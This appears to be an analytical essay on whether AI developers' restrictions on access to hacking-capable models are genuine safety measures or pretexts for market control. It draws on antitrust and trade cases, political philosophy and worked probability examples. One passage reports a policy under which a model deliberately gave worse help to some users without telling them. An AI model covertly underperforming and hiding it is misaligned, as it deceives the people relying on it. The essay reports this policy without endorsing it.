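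Evidence could help resolve some of this disagreement. A researcher could compare Glasswing partners with similar firms that applied and were refused, to see whether the partners gained customers during the restriction and kept them afterwards. The developers' accounts would show whether they turned away business they had the capacity to serve. If the lawsuit reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, the companies' internal messages about the slowdown may show whether executives mostly discussed danger or one another's market position.

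For governments, the most useful evidence would come from comparing the list of approved partners with a list of the organisations that run critical systems. Finding hospitals and electricity companies on both lists would support the safety explanation, while finding that the approved partners were political allies with no such systems to protect would support Just Security's explanation.

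## How safety rules have been used to exclude competitors in other industries

Long before 2026, courts and regulators had to decide whether safety rules protected the public or the people who imposed them. They could demand internal documents and question experts, which most people now judging AI companies cannot do. Disputes over medicines, nails, dental services and salmon show what evidence they relied on.

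### Drugs that only some buyers can get

The American drug company Celgene sold thalidomide as Thalomid and a related drug as Revlimid. Both drugs treat cancers and can harm a foetus. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell some dangerous drugs only under a safety programme called a REMS (risk evaluation and mitigation strategy). According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Judge rules Mylan monopoly suit against Celgene can continue* (2015), Celgene's programme for Revlimid allowed only certified prescribers and pharmacies to handle the drug and required patients to follow strict rules on contraception. In the dispute that followed, nobody denied that the danger was real.

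Companies that make generic drugs, which are cheaper copies, need samples of the original to test against their copy and show that the two work the same way in the body. They normally buy these samples from a distributor, but a REMS, a safety program required by the FDA, can prevent this. The generic company then has to ask the manufacturer, which will lose sales if the copy succeeds. Mondaq's *FTC Submits Amicus in Mylan v. Celgene* reports that the generic maker Mylan said distributors couldn't supply it and Celgene refused to.

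Mylan had been trying to buy Thalomid since 2003 and Revlimid since 2009. It sued in April 2014, alleging that Celgene had used the safety programme as a pretext. Its best evidence was that Celgene kept refusing to sell after the FDA found Mylan's safety protocols acceptable, according to FDA Law Blog's *New Jersey District Court Issues First Written Opinion in REMS Antitrust Litigation* (2015). If that is right, the agency responsible for drug safety had already decided that Mylan could handle the drugs safely. The FTC (2014), the US competition agency, told the court that misusing a restricted distribution programme to hold back generic drugs could break antitrust law.

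The judge said that a company generally needn't do business with a competitor, but that a duty to do so can arise when no normal business purpose justifies the refusal, as the law firm Carlson Caspers recounted in *A Duty to Deal*. In December 2014 she let Mylan's monopolisation claim go ahead. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Mylan had not yet proved anything. Celgene tried in 2018 to win without a trial and failed, according to Saiber (2018), a law firm that represented Mylan. Neither ruling settled whether the safety reason was a pretext. Celgene also had patents that ran to 2023 for Thalomid and 2027 for Revlimid, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey (2014), so it is hard to say how much of any delay came from the missing samples.

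Purchasers of the two drugs later brought their own suit, alleging a wider scheme that included the refusal to deal. The same court dismissed it in June 2024, according to Sanofi's *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2024), filed in a separate case that Mylan had brought against Sanofi.

Congress meanwhile gave generic companies a more direct route. Two congressmen had complained in 2014 that drug makers were using the safety rules as a "smokescreen", and the findings that U.S. Congress members wrote into the bill noted that some makers had cited a REMS as their justification for withholding samples. The CREATES Act became law in December 2019. As codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, it works as follows for a drug under the strictest kind of REMS:

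1. The generic developer asks the FDA for authorisation to obtain samples. The FDA has 120 days to grant it, if the developer accepts the agency's conditions. For tests on people, the developer must offer protections comparable to those of the REMS.
2. The developer sends the authorisation and a written request to a named officer of the brand company.
3. The company has 31 days to deliver enough of the drug, at no more than its wholesale list price.
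4. If it doesn't, the developer can sue. A court that finds for the developer orders the sale and awards legal costs. If the company had no legitimate business reason for the delay, the court also adds a penalty, which can be as high as the company's revenue from the drug during the delay.

The Act also removed two reasons for refusing to sell. A sale that the FDA has authorised doesn't breach the REMS, and the brand company isn't liable if the generic developer handles the drug carelessly. A generic developer no longer needs to prove why the brand company refused, because the FDA decides the safety question and the company has to follow that decision.

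It is hard to tell how much this has helped. The FDA used to publish a list of drugs for which generic developers had reported trouble getting samples. It explains in *Access to Product Samples* that it took the list down after the Act passed, because the list had served its purpose and the law now directs such complaints elsewhere. If the FDA had kept publishing the list, it might have shown whether refusals became rarer.

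### A safety complaint that Hilti never made

Hilti, based in Liechtenstein, was Europe's largest producer of nail guns that use an explosive cartridge to drive nails into building materials. The cartridges come in plastic strips, which Hilti had patented. Two small British companies, Eurofix and Bauco, made cheaper nails that fitted Hilti's guns, but their customers still needed Hilti's strips. Hilti refused to sell some customers the strips unless they also bought its nails, cut discounts for those who bought nails elsewhere, and pressed its Dutch distributor to stop supplying Eurofix. It said that the rival nails were unsafe and unreliable in its guns and that a manufacturer has a duty to protect users.

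In 1982, Eurofix complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. The Commission fined Hilti six million ecu (the forerunner of the euro) in 1987, and Hilti went to court. In *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), the Court of First Instance gave most weight to the fact that Hilti had never asked the British authorities to enforce laws against selling dangerous products and making misleading claims about them.

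Hilti argued that going to the authorities would have hurt Eurofix and Bauco more than its own measures did, but the judges didn't accept this. The authorities could have lawfully banned the nails if they had agreed with Hilti, but if they had disagreed, "Hilti would have had great difficulty in persisting in its allegations". A company that really believes its rivals' products are dangerous has good reason to risk the authorities' disagreement, and Hilti had avoided that risk for years.

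The Commission pointed to other signs that Hilti was mainly protecting its market:

- Hilti told its salesmen not to put criticism of the rival nails in writing.
- It never contacted Eurofix or Bauco about safety.
- It didn't warn users, although its own legal expert thought a reasonable manufacturer with such worries would have done so.
- It tried to keep the nails out of its guns altogether, when in many uses they raised no safety concern.

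The judges added that Hilti had produced no independent studies from the time of the dispute showing that the nails were dangerous. At least two of the technical papers it relied on dated from January 1989, more than a year after the fine. Hilti also admitted that its measures had not been the least restrictive way to reach its goal.

Hilti would have lost even if its safety concerns had been sincere, however. The judges held that it isn't a dominant company's role to remove products from the market on its own initiative because it believes, "rightly or wrongly", that they are dangerous. In its appeal, which the European Court of Justice decided in 1994, Hilti contested the market definition and the burden of proof but not the safety ruling.

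### When competitors are the regulator

Hilti had avoided the authorities, but in North Carolina competitors ran the authority that regulated the trade. The State Board of Dental Examiners regulates dentistry there, and by law six of its eight members must be practising dentists, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*. Dentists in the state began to offer teeth whitening in the early 1990s. By 2003 salons and spas also offered it, typically for $100 to $150 a session, which the FTC said was much less than dentists charged.

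Dentists then complained to the board that they were losing patients to these cheaper providers, according to *Would you have your teeth whitened at the mall?* by the law firm Campolo, Middleton & McCormick. The board sent at least 47 letters telling providers and manufacturers to stop, and warned that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. The state's law did not specifically mention whitening, but the board argued that whitening was dentistry and that it had acted in the interest of consumers.

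The FTC ruled against the board, and in 2013 a federal appeals court found substantial evidence for the agency's view of the economic effects, according to Justia's *The NC State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2013). The Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in February 2015. It held that the board did not share the exemption from antitrust law that American states have, and it didn't have to decide whether whitening in a shopping mall is dangerous. Fox Business' *Supreme Court raps dental regulators over efforts to limit competition in teeth-whitening* reported Justice Anthony Kennedy's point that the regulators had a financial interest in the market they were regulating.

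The safety concern may be valid, since a dentist who complains about losing patients can still be right that teeth-whitening bleach hurts people in untrained hands. But if injuries had prompted the dental board's letters, we would expect complaints from injured customers. The complaints that led the board to act came from competitors and were about lost business.

### Australia's ban on salmon

Governments face similar suspicions when they restrict imports for health reasons. The treaty that governs such rules is the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, usually called the SPS Agreement. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers it. It leaves each country free to protect human, animal and plant health, subject to four main conditions:

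- *Scientific basis.* A measure must rest on an assessment of the risks, and a country may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence.
- *Consistency.* A country must avoid arbitrary differences in how strictly it guards against different risks, if these lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
- *Necessity.* A measure may not restrict trade more than required. It fails if another reasonably available measure would give the same protection and restrict trade significantly less.
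- *Provisional measures.* Where the evidence is insufficient, a country may act on what it has, but it must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time.

Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon in 1975 to keep out fish diseases. Canada, which wanted to sell salmon there, complained in 1995. An Australian draft report that year recommended allowing imports of wild Pacific salmon under certain conditions, but the final report in December 1996 recommended keeping the ban.

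The case reached the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO dispute panels. Its report, *Australia* (1998), found that Australia had no proper risk assessment. Australia's 1996 report identified the diseases, but often showed only that harm was possible, not how likely it was. It also listed milder options than a ban without working out how well each would reduce the risk. The Appellate Body accepted that a country may express likelihood in words rather than numbers and may aim for zero risk, but held that unknowns do not excuse a country from assessing what it can.

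Australia also failed on consistency. It let in frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which could carry some of the same diseases and which the evidence suggested were at least as risky as the salmon. Australia couldn't explain the difference as unusual caution, because its stated goal was very low risk rather than zero risk.

The Appellate Body took the unequal treatment as a "warning signal" that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade, but not as proof, so it looked for other signs. The difference in treatment was large, since Australia banned some imports completely and admitted others, and there was no proper risk assessment. Australia had also reversed its draft recommendation without explaining why, and the panel suspected that its salmon industry had pressed for protection. The panel doubted that Australia controlled the movement of salmon within its borders as strictly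 as it controlled imports, but this carried little weight. The Appellate Body held that these signs together were enough to show that the ban was a disguised restriction.

It also dropped one sign that only restated another, a sensible precaution because the same fact described in two ways can easily look like two pieces of evidence.

Canada won on the other two grounds, but the Appellate Body could not decide whether a milder measure would have worked, because Australia's report had never evaluated the alternatives. A party that imposes a restriction without studying milder options therefore makes it harder for anyone else to show that one would have been enough.

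### Safety reasons that held up

In July 1999 Australia lifted the ban, issued new rules based on proper risk assessments, and tightened its requirements for several species of fish. Canada challenged these rules too. According to DFAT's *Australia*, a summary by the Australian foreign ministry, a WTO panel found in February 2000 that ten of the eleven new measures complied with the SPS Agreement. The panel objected to the eleventh, which let salmon leave quarantine only in a "consumer-ready" form, and to a separate ban by the state of Tasmania that was not based on a risk assessment. The two countries settled that May, and Australia kept the ten measures.

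The country, the fish and the diseases were much the same as before, but Australia now had better evidence and, as Taylor put it in a law article on the dispute, had brought the salmon rules into line with those for other fish. Part of the change was stricter rules for other fish. A restrictor can therefore pass a consistency test by tightening its other rules as well as by loosening the disputed one.

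The WTO also upheld Australia's plain packaging rules for tobacco. In June 2020, its Appellate Body rejected a challenge by Honduras and the Dominican Republic and confirmed that the rules did not break trade law (Stewart, 2020, *WTO Appellate Body Reports on Australia's Plain Packaging of Tobacco Products*). Third World Network quoted the Appellate Body's conclusion that the two countries had failed to show any inconsistency with the WTO agreements.

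None of this shows how often safety rules are pretexts. Cases reach court when someone a rule excludes has the money to fight it and expects to win, so there are no judgments on rules that nobody contests.

### Tests the cases share

Several of the cases depended on whether someone competent and disinterested had judged the danger. In Hilti's case, nobody had done so. The CREATES Act made the FDA's judgment binding on the brand company. In North Carolina, those judging the danger had a stake in the answer. Consulting an authority is informative because it can say no, so a restrictor that consults only people who are sure to agree learns little and proves little to others.

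The consistency test compares the people or products a rule keeps out with those it lets in. It worked for salmon because the comparison involved the same diseases. Mylan's complaint allows a similar comparison. A pharmacy could get Revlimid by meeting safety conditions, while Mylan said it had met the FDA's conditions and still couldn't get the drug.

Asking whether a less restrictive measure would have been enough worked best against Hilti, which could have warned its customers instead and which admitted that its measures had gone further than necessary. The CREATES Act applies the same idea in advance by having the brand company supply the drug under conditions, when it might otherwise have refused to supply it.

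Who complained, and about what, can also help show why a restriction was imposed. Mylan, Eurofix and Canada each objected to a restriction that was reducing their sales. Those who lose sales object whether or not a restriction is justified, so their objections are weak evidence of its purpose. The North Carolina dentists asked for a restriction, and their reasons are much better evidence of why the board imposed it.

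### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Hilti could have taken its safety concerns to a regulator. An American AI developer that believes a customer would misuse its model has no agency with a clear legal power to decide whether it is right. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, but it doesn't decide who may use them. Not asking a regulator therefore counts much less against Anthropic or OpenAI than it did against Hilti. The nearest equivalent to asking one is to give outside testers evidence that could prove the developer wrong.

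When the US government does decide, as with the order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 in June, its own motives may be in question, which would make it more like the dental board than the FDA. Trade law has a separate exception for national security, so a country's restrictions on AI are harder to challenge than its restrictions on fish.

The danger from AI is also newer. Doctors had known for decades what thalidomide does to a foetus, and Australia's officials could list 24 diseases of concern, but testers have had only months with models like Mythos Preview. The WTO's rule on provisional measures seems the fairest standard here. It would let a gatekeeper restrict access on incomplete evidence, as long as it kept gathering more and reviewed the restriction.

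Nails and salmon don't have malicious buyers. A generic company wants a limited quantity of a drug for a known series of tests, but someone who gets a powerful hacking model can keep putting it to new uses. Refusing a doubtful applicant for such a model is therefore more reasonable than Celgene's refusal to sell to Mylan was.

The law behind the Hilti judgment applies only to dominant companies. Hilti had about 55% of European nail gun sales and a larger share of the market for nails that fitted its guns. OpenAI's models match Anthropic's within weeks, so it would be hard to show that either company is dominant.

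Finally, these procedures are slow. Eurofix complained in 1982, Hilti agreed to suspend the practices in 1985, and the judgment came in 1991. Canada's dispute with Australia took almost five years. Even the CREATES Act, which Congress designed to be quick, allows the FDA 120 days and the manufacturer another 31, about five months in all. By comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public two months after it announced Mythos Preview.

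## Does the motive matter?

Hilti would have lost its case even if it had sincerely believed that its rivals' nails were dangerous. Some critics of AI access restrictions likewise think good motives aren't enough. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) granted that Anthropic was apparently trying to act responsibly, but objected that a private company with limited staff was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure got defended first, and that the people who would suffer from its mistakes had no say. Van Roo, in *The Mythos Paradox*, thought Anthropic had picked the most responsible option it had, but saw a problem in Anthropic being the one to choose.

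On this view, a restriction should be judged by who ends up holding the capability and on what terms. The most developed argument for it comes from political philosophy and long predates AI.

### The kind master

The Romans called a master's hold over a slave *dominatio*. In an interview with Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit recalled their image of a slave whose master is kind and gentle. The slave can do as he likes all day, but only because his master lets him, so he isn't free.

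Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination as the power to interfere with another agent's choice more or less at will, even if the dominating agent never uses it. An agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets everyone speak freely at election time. The worker has latitude but not liberty, because he still depends on the employer's permission.

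Almost everyone has some power over somebody, so Pettit needs a threshold for when that power is objectionable. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs and making contracts. People have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power. The protection need not be absolute or even legal, since the prospect of being shunned may restrain the powerful well enough.

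Suppose a water company has had access to Mythos Preview since June, and Anthropic has never interfered with it. If Anthropic can end that access at will, the company's head of security has a reason to hesitate before criticising Anthropic in public, even if Anthropic would never retaliate. Pettit's test is meant to detect this kind of deference. The organisations that spent two months lobbying for access had a similar reason to be polite.

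The theory fits less well for firms that never had access. Anthropic took nothing away from them, and a company that declines to sell something doesn't usually dominate anyone. But Pettit accepts that the basic liberties change with technology, and defending one's own computers might become one of them once attackers have models like Mythos Preview. That argument is plausible for a hospital but much less so for a firm that wants to write software faster. Anthropic would also have little power over these firms if they could buy an equally good model from another developer.

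Anthropic came closest to interference in Pettit's sense when it released Fable 5. It disclosed in a technical document that it would deliberately give worse help to people using the model to develop frontier language models, without telling them when this happened. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic soon backed down under public anger and agreed to tell users. Pettit allows for this kind of informal restraint, but it worked here only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy.

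A strict gatekeeper does not necessarily dominate anyone. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, an essay on the June order against Anthropic, pointed out that the FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons set out in law, must explain itself in writing, and faces appeals. The government did not publish the text of the June order. On Pettit's account, an agency that often refuses under rules like the FDA's may dominate less than an official who usually agrees but can refuse for any reason. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's idea to AI companies in general, arguing that they can influence elections without being properly accountable.

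Attitudes matter more in a rival theory by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the real evil is subordination, or standing beneath another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit reads him, the stronger party can undo the subordination by refusing to use or endorse its power, so a modest gatekeeper would do less wrong than a proud one. But Kolodny holds that only individual people can subordinate one another, so his theory would apply to Anthropic's executives rather than to the company.

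### Who comes next

Vetting rules, partner lists and filters can stay in place after the people in charge, and their motives, are gone. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raised this problem in June. It doubted that Anthropic had acted maliciously and thought a temporary restriction might have been right for the first model of its kind. But it warned that "less-friendly actors in Silicon Valley" could exploit the precedent to control who uses AI and what answers they get.

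Control can pass to a new chief executive, a new owner, or a government. Something like a transfer to government had happened by July, when, according to the CNBC report, Anthropic's list of partners needed the government's approval. Anthropic had been fighting the same administration over military use of its models. Leicht's *Locked Down* mentions a rumour that Anthropic's founders always expected the American security state to absorb their company, but adds that they never imagined that Emil Michael, a senior official on the other side of that fight, would do it.

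Leicht doesn't think anyone planned this. He calls the moves "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and describes officials who overreach during a scare, then lift only part of the restriction when people complain. The June order fits this pattern fairly well, since the government soon lifted it but kept its say over partners.

However, a bad successor might not need anything from a careful predecessor. The developer of any closed model can refuse customers, and the Commerce Department could have used export controls even if Project Glasswing had never existed. But Anthropic did leave others a partner list that officials could ask to approve, and a public used to some organisations having stronger models than everyone else. The successor problem is therefore more serious for a standing vetting system than for a single decision to withhold a model.

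Giving the decision to a government doesn't solve the problem, because the government then becomes the gatekeeper, and governments change hands too. The philosopher Thomas Simpson made a similar objection to Pettit's theory, arguing that if the people must control the state that protects them, the people together dominate each individual. Lovett and Pettit defended the theory against him in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Leicht's practical answer is to divide authority among intelligence and civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators, so that no successor gets all of it.

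### Motive as a forecast

The case for caring about motive is that it helps predict what a gatekeeper will do. Pettit's critics Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer make a similar argument about freedom. As Goldwater explains, they think a person's unfreedom depends on how probable interference is. On that view, a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom, and his kindness matters because it makes interference less likely.

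Suppose two developers, Harrow and Linden, announce on the same day that they have models able to break into most company networks. Each gives its model to 50 partners, cites the danger to the public, and refuses access to the same group of hospitals, which want to test their own systems. Harrow wants to prevent attacks, while Linden wants its partners, who pay well, to have something that others lack.

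In the sixth month another company publishes an open-weight model that is just as good at hacking, so restricting access to the other two models no longer protects anyone. Harrow admits the hospitals at once and everyone else soon afterwards. Linden says it now worries about competitors copying its model, and keeps its restrictions. In the eighth month a committee of legislators asks both companies for a list of the applicants they refused. Harrow provides it, but Linden says the list is a commercial secret. By the end of the year Linden has extended the restrictions to a new model for designing materials, which nobody has shown to be dangerous.

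On the day of the announcement, the two restrictions looked identical based only on who held the capability, but someone who knew the motives could have told the hospitals which company was likely to give them access.

Motive predicts some of this conduct better than the rest. By definition, Harrow had to loosen its restriction when the danger fell. But a sincere gatekeeper may refuse outside review because it fears leaks, and may extend a restriction because it sees danger in more places.

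Stratechery argued that sincerity can make things worse, because people convinced of their own good intentions excuse conduct they would otherwise question. It argued that Anthropic really believes its safety justifications, and expected the company to limit outside developers' access to its models further in the name of safety, and perhaps one day to train on customers' data for the same reason. But in October Anthropic decided to let security teams apply for access, which loosened its restrictions for one kind of work.

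The forecast also gets worse with time because of the successor problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that control of Harrow passes to someone with Linden's aims. The chance of this happening is then about 5% within six months and 41% within five years. Harrow's good motives are thus a fair reason to accept a six-month restriction but a poor reason to accept a permanent one.

### How antitrust law uses intent

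American antitrust courts have long had to decide how much intent should count. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918) concerned a rule of the Board, then the world's leading grain market. The rule, in force from 1906, applied to members bidding for grain still on its way to Chicago. Between about two in the afternoon and 9.30 the next morning, they could offer only the day's closing price. The government called this price fixing and argued that the purpose was irrelevant. The Board said it wanted shorter working hours and an end to the monopoly that four or five warehouse owners had gained in this trade. The trial judge refused to consider the Board's reasons.

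Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Court, held that this was a mistake. Every trade rule restrains somebody, so a court has to ask whether the rule regulates competition or suppresses it. Intent alone, good or bad, doesn't settle whether a rule is lawful, but "knowledge of intent may help the court to interpret facts and to predict consequences".

The Court then found that the rule covered a small part of the grain and a small part of the day, and had no appreciable effect on general market prices. The rule also spread the business among many more Chicago merchants, as one would expect if the Board had meant to break a monopoly. The Court found the rule lawful on the evidence the trial judge had admitted, so it didn't need the Board's account of its motives.

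The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) took a similar approach to a dominant company. The judges looked at what Microsoft's conduct did to competition and treated its intent as evidence of the likely effects. eWeek's *Microsofts Collateral Damage* quoted the court on Microsoft's exclusive deals with internet providers and software makers. Microsoft's only explanation for the deals was that it wanted developers to keep writing programs for Windows, which meant preserving its power. "That is not an unlawful end, but neither is it a procompetitive justification," the judges wrote.

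The other passage concerned Java, a programming language meant to let one program run on any operating system. The judges found that Microsoft had intended to deceive Java developers. The company had predicted that they would write programs that depended on Windows while believing the programs would run anywhere. This evidence of intent was useful because it included Microsoft's own forecast of its conduct's effects.

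Someone reviewing a trusted access programme could work in the same order, starting with who has the model, what everyone else loses and how much the restriction reduces the danger. They would then read the developer's internal messages to learn what it expected. If executives expected the programme to win customers from a competitor, the reviewer would know to check who changed suppliers. Intent may deserve more weight here than it did in the grain trade, because judges could look at grain prices and shipments, while the main benefit of an access restriction is preventing attacks, and prevented attacks are hard to observe.

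### Three separate questions

People arguing about access restrictions often treat three separate questions as one: whether the restriction is justified, whether the gatekeeper is to blame, and whether power is becoming concentrated.

A restriction is justified if it prevents enough harm to outweigh the burden on the people it excludes, and no milder measure would work as well. The gatekeeper's motive doesn't affect whether a restriction meets this standard. For the first six months, Linden's restriction was as justified as Harrow's, since it kept an equally dangerous tool from the same criminals. Motive matters when someone has to decide now whether to accept a restriction that the gatekeeper will run for years.

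Blame depends partly on motive. Linden deserves blame for giving a pretext. A sincere gatekeeper may also deserve blame if it ignored evidence that it was shutting out hospitals for no benefit.

Whether power is becoming concentrated depends on who has the capability, who decides, and who can overrule them, whatever their motives. That is why Forethought treats exclusive access itself as the danger in its argument about coups.

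The Algorithmic Bridge mixed up the questions in June when it claimed that Anthropic's real goal is to own and control artificial general intelligence, because the company thinks AI is unsafe in other people's hands. Every vetting scheme assumes that some people can't be trusted with a model, so this belief fits a safety motive as well as a wish for control. Even if the claim were true, holding back Mythos Preview could still have prevented attacks. Kim, in *Moral AI, Gated Access*, calls sincerity "the wrong test" and prefers to follow a company's public choices over time. That avoids guessing at motives, although a long record of choices would also reveal a good deal about them.

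Other writers keep the questions apart, at least roughly:

| Writer | Was the restriction justified? | Is the gatekeeper to blame? | Is power becoming concentrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security | Anthropic has published too little to judge | No | Yes |
| Van Roo | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stimson Center | Perhaps, for a short time | Probably not | Yes |
| Leicht | The risks are real, but officials overreached | Not of malice | Yes |
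| Stratechery | Yes, for the cautious release of Mythos | It is sincere, which is itself a worry | Yes |

All five are worried about concentration, so their agreement on it isn't a representative sample of expert opinion. It does show that people can reach that conclusion without accusing anyone of bad faith. Their answer also needs to specify when it applies and what is being concentrated. Access to Mythos Preview widened during the spring, while over the summer the power to decide who got access next moved towards a few officials in Washington.

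## Why narrowing access proves little by itself

As AI models have become better at breaking into computers, their developers have let fewer people use the strongest versions. Developers who cared only about preventing harm would do this, though critics often take it as a sign that the companies want control. The skill that makes a model dangerous also makes it valuable to whoever holds it, so as a model improves, a responsible developer and one seeking an advantage both have more reason to restrict it. After several generations of models, a few organisations would have the most capable ones, and power would be more concentrated, even if nobody had wanted that.

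This is a case of confounding, in which another factor, the danger of the model, leads to the restricted access that people are trying to interpret. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on other wards because doctors send the sickest people there, not because intensive care is harmful.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI's latest security model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws in the company's own tests and turned 948 of them into working attacks, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated the new model Critical, while its predecessor was rated High, and at first gave it only to some of the approved customers in the Daybreak Red programme. A company worried about attacks would restrict access this way, but so would one that wanted to sell exclusivity, since a tool that writes five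 times as many working attacks is worth more to a customer whose competitors don't have it.

### The objection in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 20% of gatekeepers seek control and the other 80% are safety-motivated. When a model is dangerous, almost all of them narrow access: 95% of the control-seekers and 90% of the safety-motivated. When outside testers have found a model to be low-risk, 60% of the control-seekers narrow access anyway, but only 10% of the safety-motivated do. For 1,000 gatekeepers of each kind of model, this gives:

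| | Dangerous model | Low-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Control-seekers who narrow access | 190 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Safety-motivated gatekeepers who narrow access | 720 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Share of those narrowing access who seek control | 190 of 910, or 21% | 120 of 200, or 60% |

Learning that a gatekeeper has restricted a dangerous model should raise our estimate of the chance that it seeks control from 20% to 21%. Learning that it has restricted a low-risk model should triple our estimate.

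The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a sign is if one explanation is true than if the other is. For the dangerous model it is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, and for the low-risk model it is 60 ÷ 10, or 6. To update a belief, we multiply the odds by this ratio. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.06 gives about 0.26, which is a 21% chance, and multiplying by 6 gives 1.5, which is a 60% chance. A sign with a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

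Of all 2,000 gatekeepers, 1,110 narrowed access, and 310 of those (28%) were seeking control. This percentage doesn't account for how dangerous each model is, so it is too high for the dangerous models and much too low for the others.

The results depend on the assumptions. The starting figure of 20% may be too low for the most capable models, since more people may want control of them. Even if it were 50%, news of a restriction would raise it only to 51%. The assumption that 90% of safety-motivated gatekeepers would narrow access to a dangerous model matters more. A sincere developer might instead release the model widely and rely on filters. If only half of the safety-motivated gatekeepers narrowed access, the ratio would be 1.9 and the chance would rise from 20% to 32%.

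Almost everyone with a dangerous model will restrict access to it somehow, but a gatekeeper seeking an advantage will probably make different choices about whom to admit and when to lift the restrictions. It therefore helps to compare how gatekeepers with about equally dangerous models narrow access.

This works only if the gatekeeper doesn't control the danger rating. Suppose the 120 control-seekers who restricted low-risk models had persuaded everyone that their models were dangerous. Control-seekers would then account for 310 of the 1,030 restrictions on supposedly dangerous models, or 30%. Exaggerating the danger is an obvious strategy, because it makes a suspicious restriction look routine. OpenAI rated the danger of GPT-6 Cyber using its own tests. Some outside evidence supports the rating. The model found 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity, and the UK's AI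 Security Institute found in December that the general model underlying it could break into a well-secured test network.

### Why several signs may amount to one

An observer could try to compensate for weak signs by collecting many of them. If each sign doubled the odds that a gatekeeper sought control, four signs would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability from 20% to 80%. This calculation is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know the gatekeeper's motive, seeing one sign doesn't make another more likely.

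Signs of why a developer restricts access are rarely independent. Suppose a developer has a short list of partners, most of them very large firms, and each fact alone is twice as probable for a control-seeker as for a safety-motivated developer. The second fact adds little to the first, because a safety-motivated developer with a short list will also mostly choose large firms, which make the most widely used software. If, among developers with short lists, 90% of control-seekers and 85% of safety-motivated developers choose mostly large firms, then the short list doubles the odds of control-seeking and the firms' size multiplies them by only 90/85. Together, the two facts raise a 20% chance of control-seeking to about 35%. Doubling the odds for each fact, as if the two were independent, would wrongly raise it to 50%.

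Under any explanation, the probability of seeing two signs is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given the first*. People usually leave out that condition. The WTO's judges avoided a simpler form of this mistake in the salmon dispute by refusing to count a sign that only restated another.

Reassuring signs need the same care. If a company publishes a statement of principles, promises to widen access and describes its vetting as objective in a single announcement, these are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because the same people probably wrote them together.

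### Cheap signs and costly ones

Companies can easily copy each other's language about access. In April OpenAI published a cyber defence plan whose stated aim was "democratizing access" to defensive tools for "trusted actors". In October it wrote, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, of a "defender's window", which is nearly the same as the head start that Anthropic gave as its reason for limiting Mythos Preview. Both companies may be sincere. But a company that wanted exclusive control could publish the same sentences, and if the public began to trust companies that used them, such a company would be the first to do so.

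Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when a sign can be trusted. In its example, employers can't tell which applicants are more productive. Some applicants produce 1 unit and others produce 2. An amount of schooling y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y ÷ 2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of schooling, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

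A less productive worker who gets the schooling ends up with 2 − y*, which is more than 1 only if y* is below 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. If employers set the requirement, y*, between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers will go to school. Employers can then rely on the certificate even if the schooling taught nothing.

The certificate is informative because it costs one group more than the other. If it cost both groups the same, it would reveal nothing, however high the cost. People often overlook this when they argue that an AI company must be sincere because its caution is expensive.

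A costly promise could help distinguish Harrow, the invented developer that wants to prevent attacks, from Linden, the one that wants an advantage for its partners. Suppose each could promise to pay $50 million if it still restricted the model after outside testers found freely available models just as dangerous. Harrow would plan to open access by then anyway. If there were a 5% chance that the testers declared the danger over too early and Harrow had to pay, the promise would cost it $2.5 million on average. To avoid paying, Linden would have to open access and lose an advantage worth, say, $30 million. If the promise earned a company $10 million in goodwill, only Harrow would make it.

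If the goodwill were worth $40 million, Linden would make the promise too, and observers could no longer tell the companies apart. But Linden would then have to open access when the danger passed, which is what the excluded hospitals wanted. A well-designed commitment can therefore be useful even when observers can't infer a company's motives from it.

### What Anthropic's share price showed

The sales a developer gives up by withholding a model are weak evidence of a safety motive, because a developer seeking control would expect to recover some of that revenue. The warning that comes with the restriction may also attract customers. Bloomberg Tax's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that by June, critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning advertising its products by describing how dangerous they were.

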